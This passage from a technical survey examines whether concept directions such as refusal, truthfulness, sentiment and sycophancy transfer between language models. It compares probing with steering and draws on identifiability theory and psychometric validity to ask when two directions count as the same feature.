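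A fitted maximum can mislead if the model's output becomes incoherent before reaching it. In one OLMo model, induced refusal in the agent setting rose to almost 100% at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43, where nearly all the output was incoherent. The half-effect point on the fitted curve was beyond the strength at which refusal collapsed, and Pinto excluded that case from the main claims.

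Potency is more informative within a model than between models. If a carried direction needs twice the strength of the native one in the same target, perhaps only half of it lies along the native direction. Between models, the units differ. Armstrong and colleagues measured strength relative to the typical length of each model's hidden states. The lowest tested setting at which the native direction made the model refuse half of all harmless requests was 0.1 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. This difference does not show that the two refusal directions represent different things.

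*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) defines recovery as the area under the carried direction's curve divided by the area under the native direction's. This avoids choosing a single strength, but a potent direction with a low maximum can have the same area as a weaker one with a high maximum, so potency and maximum still need to be reported separately.

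### A comparison by win rate

Ayushi Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (August 2026) transferred concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to Pinto, it reports a win rate, the share of cases in which steering has an effect at each pair's best positive strength. The win rate was 71.0% for transferred directions, 68.0% for native directions, and 65.7% for a baseline. The transferred directions' advantage was not significant (p = 0.14).

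That result does not show that carried and native directions are equally good either. With only five models, a gap of 3 points and this p-value imply a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 7.5 points. A bigger problem is that the baseline scores close to the native direction, so this measure cannot show that the carried direction matches the native one.

Choosing the best strength also inflates the rate. Suppose a direction does nothing, a win is any positive change, and the measured change at each strength is independent noise. The chance that at least one of k strengths gives a positive change is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 50% for one strength, 75% for two and 94% for four. Agarwal's models had between one and four usable strengths for each method. Real measurements at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller. Still, Pinto notes that the same carried directions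 had an average effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength.

Even a win rate of 100% for both directions would not establish that they are the same, because the win rate does not measure the size of the effect, the steering strength needed, which prompts are affected or the side effects. Two unrelated directions that both make a model slightly more cheerful would have the same win rate for happiness.

Agarwal also found that steering with carried directions worked less well in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues did not find this for refusal. In their two smallest target models, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, steering with the carried direction recovered 97% and 102% of the native effect when the texts used to fit the map included harmful and harmless instructions.

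### The same behaviour by different routes

The general objection to matching by behaviour is that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers of mind call this multiple realisation. Hilary Putnam's example was pain, which a human and an octopus might both feel although their nervous systems have little in common. Similarly, a judge would call two models sycophantic if both agreed with a mistaken user, even though steering might have lowered one model's confidence in its own answer and strengthened the other's tendency to please users.

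There is evidence that steering sometimes produces the intended result for an unintended reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took steering interventions meant to repair faulty reasoning and tested them on logical rules that the models already handled well. It found that the interventions often just pushed the model towards one answer label. On a benchmark where that label is usually right, this bias looks like better reasoning.

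Different directions within one model can produce the same behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used directions from several datasets to make models acknowledge a cue from the prompt in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, most of these directions had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but one worked without aligning with the rest. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the directions were moderately aligned but had no reliable effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, emotion directions transferred from another model steered the target model even when they matched its own directions only modestly.

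A single shared behaviour is therefore weak evidence that two directions are the same feature. A natural response is to compare much more of the behaviour with a graded signature, which lists how much each of many traits changes on many prompts and at several steering strengths, including unintended side effects. Suppose a judge records whether each of ten traits rises, falls or stays the same. If each trait had an independent one-in-three chance of agreeing, two unrelated directions would agree on all ten once in 59,049 cases.

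Real traits are not independent, which weakens the reply but does not defeat it. Six broad contrasts accounted for most of the variation among Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 directions, so ten traits may amount to two or three separate tests. If they amount to two, the chance of full agreement is one in nine. Both models also learned from human writing, in which flattery and agreement often occur together, so different mechanisms could produce the same side effects in each model. A useful signature needs traits that usually occur together but can occur separately.

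### Persona traits as a test case

Character traits are a good test case because one method extracts them in the same way from any model. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and takes the mean difference between hidden states with and without the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The description of sycophancy in *Steering at the Source* (2026) covers praise, agreement and telling users what they want to hear.

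Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred three of these directions, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, from Llama to Qwen using their crosscoder. They found the shared features whose Llama vectors were closest to the trait's direction, then averaged the matching Qwen vectors, weighted by closeness. No single feature would have been enough, since the highest cosine between a trait's direction and any of the 131,072 features was 0.38. Under steering, Qwen's sycophantic replies closely resembled Llama's. But resemblance between replies is a coarse test, and Syed's failed controls are a reason to compare it with the effect of steering with random directions.

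A finer comparison would divide each trait into parts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a judge to score such parts in the texts used to extract the directions. The parts of evil came from the psychologist Roy Baumeister's account of its roots. The evil profile kept a stable shape during training, with little evil from wounded pride or idealism, although sadism grew early on. The sycophantic texts rarely offered emotional validation. Applying the same scoring to steered text from two models would show whether their "evil" directions produce the same kinds of evil in the same proportions.

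The parts of a trait may be separate features. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets fall into two clusters, and that probes worked very well on new data from their own cluster but poorly on the other. Deception datasets did not divide this way. If one model's sycophancy direction came mostly from the first cluster and another's from the second, steering could raise an overall sycophancy score equally in both models even though the directions might represent different features.

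Prompts can be designed to test why a steered model agrees with users. Suppose a prompt states the correct answer and cites a reliable source before the user contradicts it. A model that agreed because steering lowered its confidence should now agree less often, while a model steered towards pleasing people should agree about as often as before.

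## Why detection and steering can give different answers

The direction that best detects a concept in a model may be a poor direction for steering that same model, though researchers often use one direction for both. Two models' detection directions can therefore match even when their steering directions don't.

### A two-dimensional example

The same problem arises in brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights could cut the wrong tissue. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best detector subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), even though the second sensor records no brain signal.

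Their numerical example also works for a language model of width two. Suppose the hidden states average (1.5, 0) on positive reviews and (−1.5, 0) on negative ones, so the mean difference is (3, 0). Within each group, the states are normally distributed with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates. The entry −0.30 means that when the first coordinate is above its group's average, the second tends to be below. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but it helps a detector correct for noise in the first. The best linear detector, Σ⁻¹(3, 0), points along (1, 2) and misclassifies 1.0% of reviews, compared with 6.9% for the mean difference.

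Steering along the detector direction, (1, 2), works badly if the later layers take sentiment from the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises that coordinate by 1, while the same push along the detector raises it by only 0.45. A push of length 3 along the detector moves the average negative state to (−0.16, 2.68). The second coordinate is now about seven standard deviations from its mean, so the later layers receive a state that ordinary text would almost never produce.

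### From the detector to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker connect the two directions with a family,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they choose. At λ = 0 this is the best detector, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension, which is (1.02 + 0.15)/2 = 0.585 in the example.

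| λ | Direction of length 1 | Reviews misclassified | Rise in first coordinate per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.1τ | (0.57, 0.82) | 1.4% | 0.57 |
| τ | (0.93, 0.38) | 4.7% | 0.93 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 6.9% | 1.00 |

In real models, detection works best at a λ above zero. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer texts than dimensions, so their estimate of Σ had no inverse, and a very small λ would give too much weight to axes along which the sampled states barely vary.

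The steering column applies when the later layers use only the first coordinate. If they used the score h₁ + 2h₂ instead, (1, 2) would be the best steering direction, with 2.2 times the effect of the mean difference. Researchers rarely know which score the later layers use, and EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, proves in a blog post that the mean difference is the safest choice when they don't. Any linear score that predicts the concept better than a constant guess has a positive inner product with the mean difference, so pushing along the mean difference always raises the score. Pushing along any other direction lowers at least one such score. For example, h₁ − h₂ is higher on average for positive reviews, but pushing along (1, 2) lowers it. The proof guarantees only the sign of the effect, so experiments are needed to measure how much better the mean difference is in practice.

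### Both uses in the same model

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark compared truth directions computed as a mean difference with those found by a trained probe. They extracted the directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the mean difference moved the model's output on false statements 77% of the way to its output on true ones. Adding the direction from a trained probe with similar accuracy moved it only 13% of the way. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%.

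Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score from its average on false statements to its average on true ones. The push therefore gets shorter as the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference grows. In the two-dimensional example, the push would have length 1.34 along the detector's direction and length 3 along the mean difference.

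Like Luo and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing pushes with the same side effect, a small, fixed change in next-token probabilities on neutral text. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

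They tested 14 directions from the family in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. "Matched" means they used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | λ for best detection | λ for best steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
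| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

In every row, the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection is, even with matched texts. The size of the gap is much less stable. The 130% for Gemma arises mainly because the matched prompt cut the mean difference's effect by two-thirds. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference in the main experiment, but with matched texts that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

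Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Directions nearer the mean difference steered better in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had no effect. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of layer, although the 60 combinations are not independent, since they come from three models and two datasets.

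A direction can also steer well while detecting poorly. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, yet steering along it clearly changed the model's answers. Most of the direction's length lies along axes that have little to do with truthfulness. These axes add noise to a probe's score, but they don't stop the rest of the direction from changing the answers.

### Both uses between models

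Sadeghi and Becker then carried both kinds of direction between the three models, using the separate rules for probes and displacements. They measured a carried probe by the share of the native probe's above-chance AUROC that it kept:

(AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of native probe − 0.5).

Testing two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on six ordered pairs of models gives twelve cases. Probes carried from one model to the other kept 81% to 91% of the native performance. Carried mean differences recovered 44% to 93% of the native steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, this percentage was lower than the probe's.

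Rules fixed in advance counted recovery of 80% or more as strong sharing and recovery below 50% as weak. Nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering recovery fell between the two thresholds. Two cases showed strong sharing for both detection and steering, and one showed strong sharing for detection but weak sharing for steering. Each model appears in several cases, so anything unusual about Gemma affects most of the results.

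The probes' advantage comes partly from the use of AUROC, which cannot exceed 1 and was already close to 1 for the native probes. If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried probe separates the two groups by a third fewer standard deviations, the carried probe's AUROC would be about 0.895, which still counts as keeping 84% of the native probe's AUROC above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation in standard deviations, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native separation. They beat steering recovery in 9 of the 12 cases, including all six truthfulness cases, compared with 11 under AUROC.

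The maps may also explain some of the loss in steering. They accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% in the concept texts, which could have weakened the directions they carried over. The main comparison also uses different directions for the two uses, the best probe for detection and the mean difference for steering. At 10τ for both uses, probes still kept about 80% or more. Steering recovery was 63% to 85% for sentiment, but for truthfulness it was close to 100% in three cases and 40% to 50% in the other three. The evidence therefore supports a tendency for detection to transfer better, with clear exceptions.

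### Probes that fail under intervention

The way researchers fit a probe can make it useless for steering. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes in Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people. They tested each probe's direction by swapping one person's component along it for another's, then checking whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. They compared the probes with a direction they trained on the results of such swaps, using distributed alignment search.

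| Direction | Detection error | Error after swap | Angle to swap-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe, best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Swap-trained | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Without any swap, the error was also 13.7, so the probe with the lowest detection error had no useful effect on the model. The cause is a familiar weakness of least squares. Along each principal axis of the hidden states, a probe with ridge penalty α has the weight

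c / (s² + α/n),

where c is the covariance between the state's coordinate on that axis and the birth year, s² is the variance along the axis and n is the number of people.

Suppose birth year has variance 1. Without a penalty, a useful axis with variance 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year gets a weight of 0.25. An irrelevant axis with variance 0.0001 will have a covariance of about 0.0001 with birth year by chance in a sample of 8,000, which gives it a weight of about 1. With the penalty of 10,000 that worked best in Llama, the useful axis's weight becomes 0.19 and the irrelevant axis's becomes about 0.0001.

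Accuracy on new data is not enough to show that a probe's direction will steer a model. In Llama, testing on new people did reveal the problem with the least-squares probe, whose error rose to 0.38 while the ridge probe's rose only to 0.28. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, and steering with it still had virtually no effect.

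These findings fit those of Sadeghi and Becker, because ridge regression on a concept with two values gives exactly their family, with λ = α/n. But Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model and one numerical attribute. They also chose the best penalty by its effect on the swaps, so choosing it by detection accuracy might give a worse direction. The Llama result concerns single directions, while the result in the small transformer concerns a plane.

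In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a single direction in a Gemma model detected whether earlier gains or losses in a gambling-style task had been realised. The direction generalised to new prompts but did not reliably control the model's risky choices.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B into features. Only 12 of the 100 features closest to the probe were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used to rank the features, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The experiment shows that a probe can combine parts the model uses heavily with parts it uses little, but it does not show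 that the whole probe would fail at steering.

### Shared information with little effect on answers

Usama and Chang argue that language models share information about whether their answers are correct but hardly use it. They studied 16 models from eight families. Their transfer results cover 14 models, and their larger removal experiment covers eight. Probes carried from one model to another were about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome, and removing the information changed few answers.

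This is weak evidence about matching directions. The models have different widths, and Usama and Chang do not explain how they applied a probe from one to another. They also removed a subspace based on the probe's weights, which may not remove the concept. If we remove the component along (1, 2) from every state in the two-dimensional example, a new probe can still classify 90% of reviews correctly. EleutherAI points out that erasing all linear information about a two-valued concept requires removing the difference between the means of its two classes. A model could therefore use information about correctness and still give the same answers after the removal.

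Looking for changed answers may also miss the effect of steering, because a model that represents its answer as probably wrong might express doubt or decline to answer without having a better answer to give. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by steering towards "unknown", a direction based mostly on questions that the models had declined. On wrong answers that a model seldom repeated when asked again, steering made it decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often, compared with 1 to 9 points for random directions with the same side effect. Related information can thus affect whether a model answers, even if it rarely changes which answer the model gives.

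The gap between detection and steering was wider for "unknown" than for truthfulness or sentiment. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of the native performance, while carried steering directions recovered 30% to 79% of the native effect. The models' labels for this concept agree only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which may explain part of the loss.

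### A match for detection but not for steering

Truthfulness avoids the labelling problem because a statement is true or false regardless of the model. The clearest mismatch for this concept is between Llama and Gemma.

| Concept | Source and target | Detection kept | Steering recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% |
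| Sentiment | Llama to Gemma | 86% | 72% |

The first row is the only case that met the preset standard for sharing in detection but not in steering. Llama's truthfulness probe works almost as well in Gemma as Gemma's own, but Llama's steering direction, when carried into Gemma, has only 44% of the effect of Gemma's own. That is just below the cut-off, and a better map might raise it. But the probe transferred well even though the reverse map that carried it explained only 15% of the variance in the truthfulness texts.

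The angle between the steering directions would not have predicted these results. Llama's carried direction had a cosine of at least 0.53 with Gemma's own direction for truthfulness and a slightly negative cosine for sentiment, yet steering worked much better for sentiment. Gemma's own sentiment direction consists mostly of components unrelated to sentiment, so another direction can have a negative cosine with it without pointing away from the concept.

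Whether Llama and Gemma have the same truthfulness direction therefore depends on whether the direction is used for detection or steering, and on which model is the source and which is the target. A claim that they share one must specify both. Llama's probe may be a reasonable starting point for monitoring Gemma for false statements, but someone who wants to make Gemma more truthful should extract a steering direction from Gemma itself.

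## When two directions count as the same feature

Llama's truthfulness direction matches Gemma's well as a probe but only partly as a steering direction, so whether they count as the same feature depends on the standard of sameness. Each criterion for matching directions relies on such a standard. When defined exactly, the standards are mostly independent of one another.

### Five definitions of sameness

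Let u be a direction in model A and v a direction in model B.

- **Same procedure:** one extraction procedure, applied to the same contrast dataset, produced both u and v.
- **Same relations:** cos(u, uⱼ) = cos(v, vⱼ) for every other concept j on an agreed list.
- **Same under a blind map:** v = kMu for some positive number k, where researchers fitted the matrix M to the two models' hidden states without using the concept. (Probes need the transpose of the reverse map instead.)
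- **Same causal role:** at suitable strengths, steering along u and along v changes the score of every shared output by the same amount on every prompt.
- **Same behaviour:** steering along u and along v changes the traits that a judge rates by the same amount.

Researchers can make any two directions meet the same-procedure standard by choosing how to extract them. The other four standards depend on facts about the models, and real directions meet them only approximately.

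### Which definitions imply which

If h_B = Mh_A + b holds exactly on every contrast text, M maps A's mean difference to B's, as a map fitted closely on a concept's own texts does. The procedure and the map then pick out the same pair of directions. But exact correspondence is a strong assumption, and Sadeghi and Becker's maps left more than half of the variance in the concept texts unexplained. Even an exact correspondence would not show that the pair represents the intended concept, because M would map a direction for tone or length just as exactly.

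A blind map also preserves relations if it is a rotation combined with uniform scaling, but not if it stretches some axes more than others. Conversely, if the relations are equal, a rotation exists. Suppose uᵢ·uⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ for every pair of concepts, and send each combination Σcᵢuᵢ in model A to Σcᵢvᵢ in model B. Both combinations have squared length Σcᵢcⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ), summed over all i and j, so the rule preserves every length. It is also consistent, because a combination that is zero in A is zero in B. A linear rule that preserves lengths also preserves angles, so it is a rotation between the subspaces spanned by the two sets of directions, whatever the widths of the models. If only the cosines are equal, the same proof works after scaling every direction to length 1.

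The proof requires the whole table of inner products, not just the similarity profile of one concept. The rotation is also defined by the concept directions, not chosen independently of them. It may fail to map ordinary hidden states from A to B. If so, the two models arrange the listed concepts alike but differ in how texts activate them.

Equal changes in scores lead to equal behaviour only if the models start from the same scores. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of refusal by 2 in both models. A model that refused 2% of harmless requests will then refuse 13%, while one that refused 50% will refuse 88%. Models can also get the same ratings from a judge after different changes in scores, because the judge rates only a few traits.

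Two networks can produce the same outputs and still have different internal geometry. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves this for two-layer linear networks. In one example, a network solves its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant. This is possible because the second layer can ignore some hidden dimensions, so the first layer's values there can be anything. Among solutions with the smallest possible representations, the representations can differ only by rotations and reflections.

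Two directions can match geometrically but have different causal roles. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) proves this by changing only a network's output weights, which changes its outputs but leaves every hidden activation the same on every input. Two models' truthfulness directions could therefore match on every geometric test even if only one model's answers depend on its direction.

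### What equal outputs guarantee

Identifiability theory asks how far a model's outputs determine its representations. Its best-known result for language models concerns the final hidden state, f(x), for a text x. The score of a word y is f(x)·g(y), where g(y) is the word's output vector, and the model converts scores into probabilities. Probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so let g₀(y) be g(y) minus the output vector of a fixed reference word. If two models give every word the same probability after every text, then

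f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for all x and y.

Suppose both models have width d. Choose d words whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Build L′ from the same words in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x), and the same matrix relates the two models' final states for every text x. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a version for equal scores and proves that the matrix is unique if the states and output vectors span the whole space. The output vectors transform by the inverse transpose of this matrix, as probes do.

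The theorem does not guarantee that angles are preserved, because the matrix can be any invertible one. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different width with a shared vocabulary. Suppose A has width three but its vectors g₀(y) all lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, while B has width two and gives the same probabilities. The first two coordinates of A's states are then a linear function of B's states, but the third can be anything, since it never affects a score.

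Models with identical outputs may share some properties of their concept directions but not others. In one model, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that in another model with the same outputs, these differences may be parallel only in the part of the space that affects scores. However, some linear probes carry over. For example, a probe may predict from a text's final state how the model would answer if someone added "Is the text written in English?" If the probe relies only on the part of the space that affects scores, every model with the same outputs has such a probe.

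Separately trained language models do not have equal outputs, however, and nearly equal outputs do not guarantee that a linear map relates the models' final states. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models for which no such map exists, even as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs approaches zero. This divergence is closely related to the usual training loss.

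This can happen because of rare words. Suppose one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence, but the geometry depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ by 6.9. Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that perform similarly well but have dissimilar representations. They define a stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across texts and words, and prove that models close by that measure have similar representations.

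Most concept directions come from middle layers, which these theorems do not cover. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for any layer. If training fixes a network's outputs, the representations at an earlier layer in two training runs agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

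ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ.

Here c and Δ are constants, and 1 + L limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink the distance between nearby states. If the layers preserve distances exactly, L and the error are both 0. The bound grows quickly as L rises from 0, reaching 0.46cΔ at L = 0.1, which is more than a quarter of its value at L = 1.

The theorem compares two runs of the same model that both reach the minimum of the same loss, so it applies to two training runs of Llama but not to Llama and Gemma. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test. They also show that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes, can remove the remaining ambiguity except for the order and signs of the axes. The two runs would then have nearly the same coordinates.

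A direction that recurs in every training run may still not match a real factor behind the data, and concluding that it does requires further assumptions. For example, a direction thought to represent truth could instead track an encyclopaedic tone.

### Why a similarity threshold cannot define identity

If x is the same as y and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z, but similarity above a threshold does not carry over in this way. Suppose researchers count two directions as the same feature when their cosine is at least 0.8, an angle of at most 36.9 degrees, after a rotation maps one into the other's space. If the directions in models A and B are 36.9 degrees apart, and those in B and C are too, the directions in A and C can be 73.7 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.28. With a fourth model in the chain, the cosine between the first and last directions can fall to −0.35.

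In general, if the cosines of two steps are a and b, the cosine between the end points is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

To guarantee a cosine of 0.8 after two steps, each step needs a cosine of about 0.95. This bound covers the worst case, in which both steps turn the direction the same way. In a wide model, two unrelated deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the first and last directions is about the product of the two steps' cosines. For two steps of 0.8, that is 0.64, which is still below the original threshold of 0.8.

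Rank correlations between similarity profiles obey the same bound, because a rank correlation is the cosine between two lists of ranks after subtracting each list's average. High correlations therefore limit drift across successive comparisons. If two successive correlations both equal 0.987, the median that Scherbakov and colleagues found, the first and last profiles must have a correlation of at least about 0.95.

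Learned maps can add to the drift, because mapping a direction from model A to B and then to C may give a different result from mapping it straight from A to C. Researchers who want to claim that ten models share a feature should therefore test all 45 pairs. Comparing nine of them with one reference model takes fewer tests, but it supports only the claim that each resembles the reference.

### Telling honesty from warmth

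If model A's honesty direction, mapped into model B's space, had a cosine of 0.6 with B's honesty direction, the similarity would be far above chance. But it would be poor evidence of a match if the mapped direction had a cosine of 0.7 with B's warmth direction.

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring one trait, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement with measures of other traits. They collected both in a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

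One of their examples used 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. The honesty ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the test's scores for courtesy (0.14) and school drive (0.15). The ratings evidently reflected a general impression of each child more than the child's honesty.

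Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, which apply to language models if concepts replace traits and models replace methods.

1. A's honesty must match B's honesty well above chance.
2. A's honesty must match B's honesty better than it matches B's warmth, and B's honesty must match A's honesty better than it matches A's warmth.
3. A's honesty must match B's honesty better than it matches A's own warmth.
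4. The concepts must have the same pattern of relations within each model and between models.

The fourth requirement resembles a comparison of similarity profiles. The third is hard to meet for close neighbours. In Qwen3-8B, warmth and empathy are almost parallel, so if the map is noisy, even a perfect counterpart of warmth from another model could end up further from warmth than empathy is. Campbell and Fiske found that few psychological tests met the third requirement. The second requirement is more useful for close neighbours, because errors in the map affect both of the cosines it compares.

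The analogy also reveals a weakness in most experiments on matching directions, which use the same contrast dataset in both models. Campbell and Fiske called agreement between very similar methods reliability and used validity only for agreement between very different ones. The texts are part of the method, so directions extracted from the same dataset come from partly the same method. A stronger test would extract the honesty direction from one dataset in A and from an independently written dataset in B, and do the same for warmth. Noël's results suggest that many concepts would be unlikely to pass, since rewording a contrast greatly changed the direction even within one model.

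### Hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly when the two models do not divide up concepts in the same way or do not use them alike.

| Case | Same procedure | Same relations | Same under a blind map | Same causal role | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature in A is two in B | yes | partly | no, two map to one | no | on coarse ratings |
| The concept covers more texts in A | yes | partly | on shared texts | on shared texts | on shared texts |
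| The concept fills several dimensions | yes | partly | as a subspace | partly | partly |
| The direction detects in both but steers only A | yes | possibly | as a probe | no | no |
| Equal effects, different geometry | possibly | no | no | yes | yes, from equal starting scores |

A feature in a small model can split into several in a larger one. Suppose a small model has one direction for negative emotion, and a large one has perpendicular directions t₁ for anger and t₂ for sadness. If a map carries the small model's direction to (t₁ + t₂)/√2, its cosine with each is 0.71. A threshold of 0.7 would match it to both, and treating matches as identities would make anger and sadness the same feature. Steering distinguishes them more clearly, because steering along the small model's direction makes both angry and sad words more likely, while steering along t₁ makes only angry words more likely.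 The small model's direction therefore corresponds to the combination of the two features and is not identical to either.

Suppose A's truth direction separates true statements from false ones in both geography and arithmetic, but B's does so only in geography. The two may agree by every standard on geography texts, but researchers should then claim only that they are the same feature on those texts. A map fitted on too few arithmetic texts would also fail on arithmetic, so researchers should add more of them to the fitting data before concluding that B's direction has a narrower scope.

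A concept can occupy several dimensions. Suppose truthfulness occupies the same plane in two models after a rotation, but the contrast texts give the direction (3, 1) in one and (1, 3) in the other. The cosine between these directions is only 0.6, even though the planes are identical. Comparing the planes would be more accurate, but it would also make false matches more likely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, ran such a comparison for sycophancy in 23 models from four families. In each model, they selected 42 to 101 feed-forward units associated with sycophancy and reduced their values to a smaller set of coordinates. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of coordinates in each model that correlate most highly over shared examples, then those with the next highest correlation, and so on. They did this for the units'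 activations and for their contributions to the layer's output, and repeated it with random units.

| Correlation between models | Sycophancy units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, activations | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Highest, contributions | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Average, activations | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Average, contributions | 0.65 | 0.23 |

A highest correlation of 0.8 would therefore not be evidence of a shared concept. Sampling error explains little of the random units' scores. If the comparison used all 6,678 sycophancy examples, the highest correlation between two unrelated sets of 66 coordinates would be only about 0.2. The random units probably score high because almost any selection of units responds to general properties of a text, such as its length. The average correlations separate sycophancy from the random units much better, and they are well below 1. Wang and colleagues conclude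 that the models share a leading core, while the remaining dimensions are specific to each model.

Two directions may detect the same concept in their respective models when only one of them changes its model's output, as happened with the capitulation direction in models of different sizes. The two then match as probes but differ in causal role. If neither direction has any effect, they count as having the same causal role even if they detect unrelated concepts, because all inert directions have the same effect profile. A claim that two directions share a causal role therefore has to require a minimum effect.

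GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean across coordinates, so adding the same constant to every coordinate of a steering direction changes its cosines with other directions but not its effects. The original and shifted directions therefore count as the same feature for steering, though directions with equal effects can still differ as probes.

### When a direction represents a concept

Some of these disagreements are about what it takes for part of a model to represent a property at all. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adapts three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science.

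- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the hidden state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding gives one test for whether a model's states carry information about a property and another for whether the model uses that information. The states carry the information if a probe can predict the property from them. To test for use, a researcher makes the states less informative about the property and checks whether the model performs worse. The change has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unaffected. Removing a single direction often fails this condition because another probe can recover the property from what remains.

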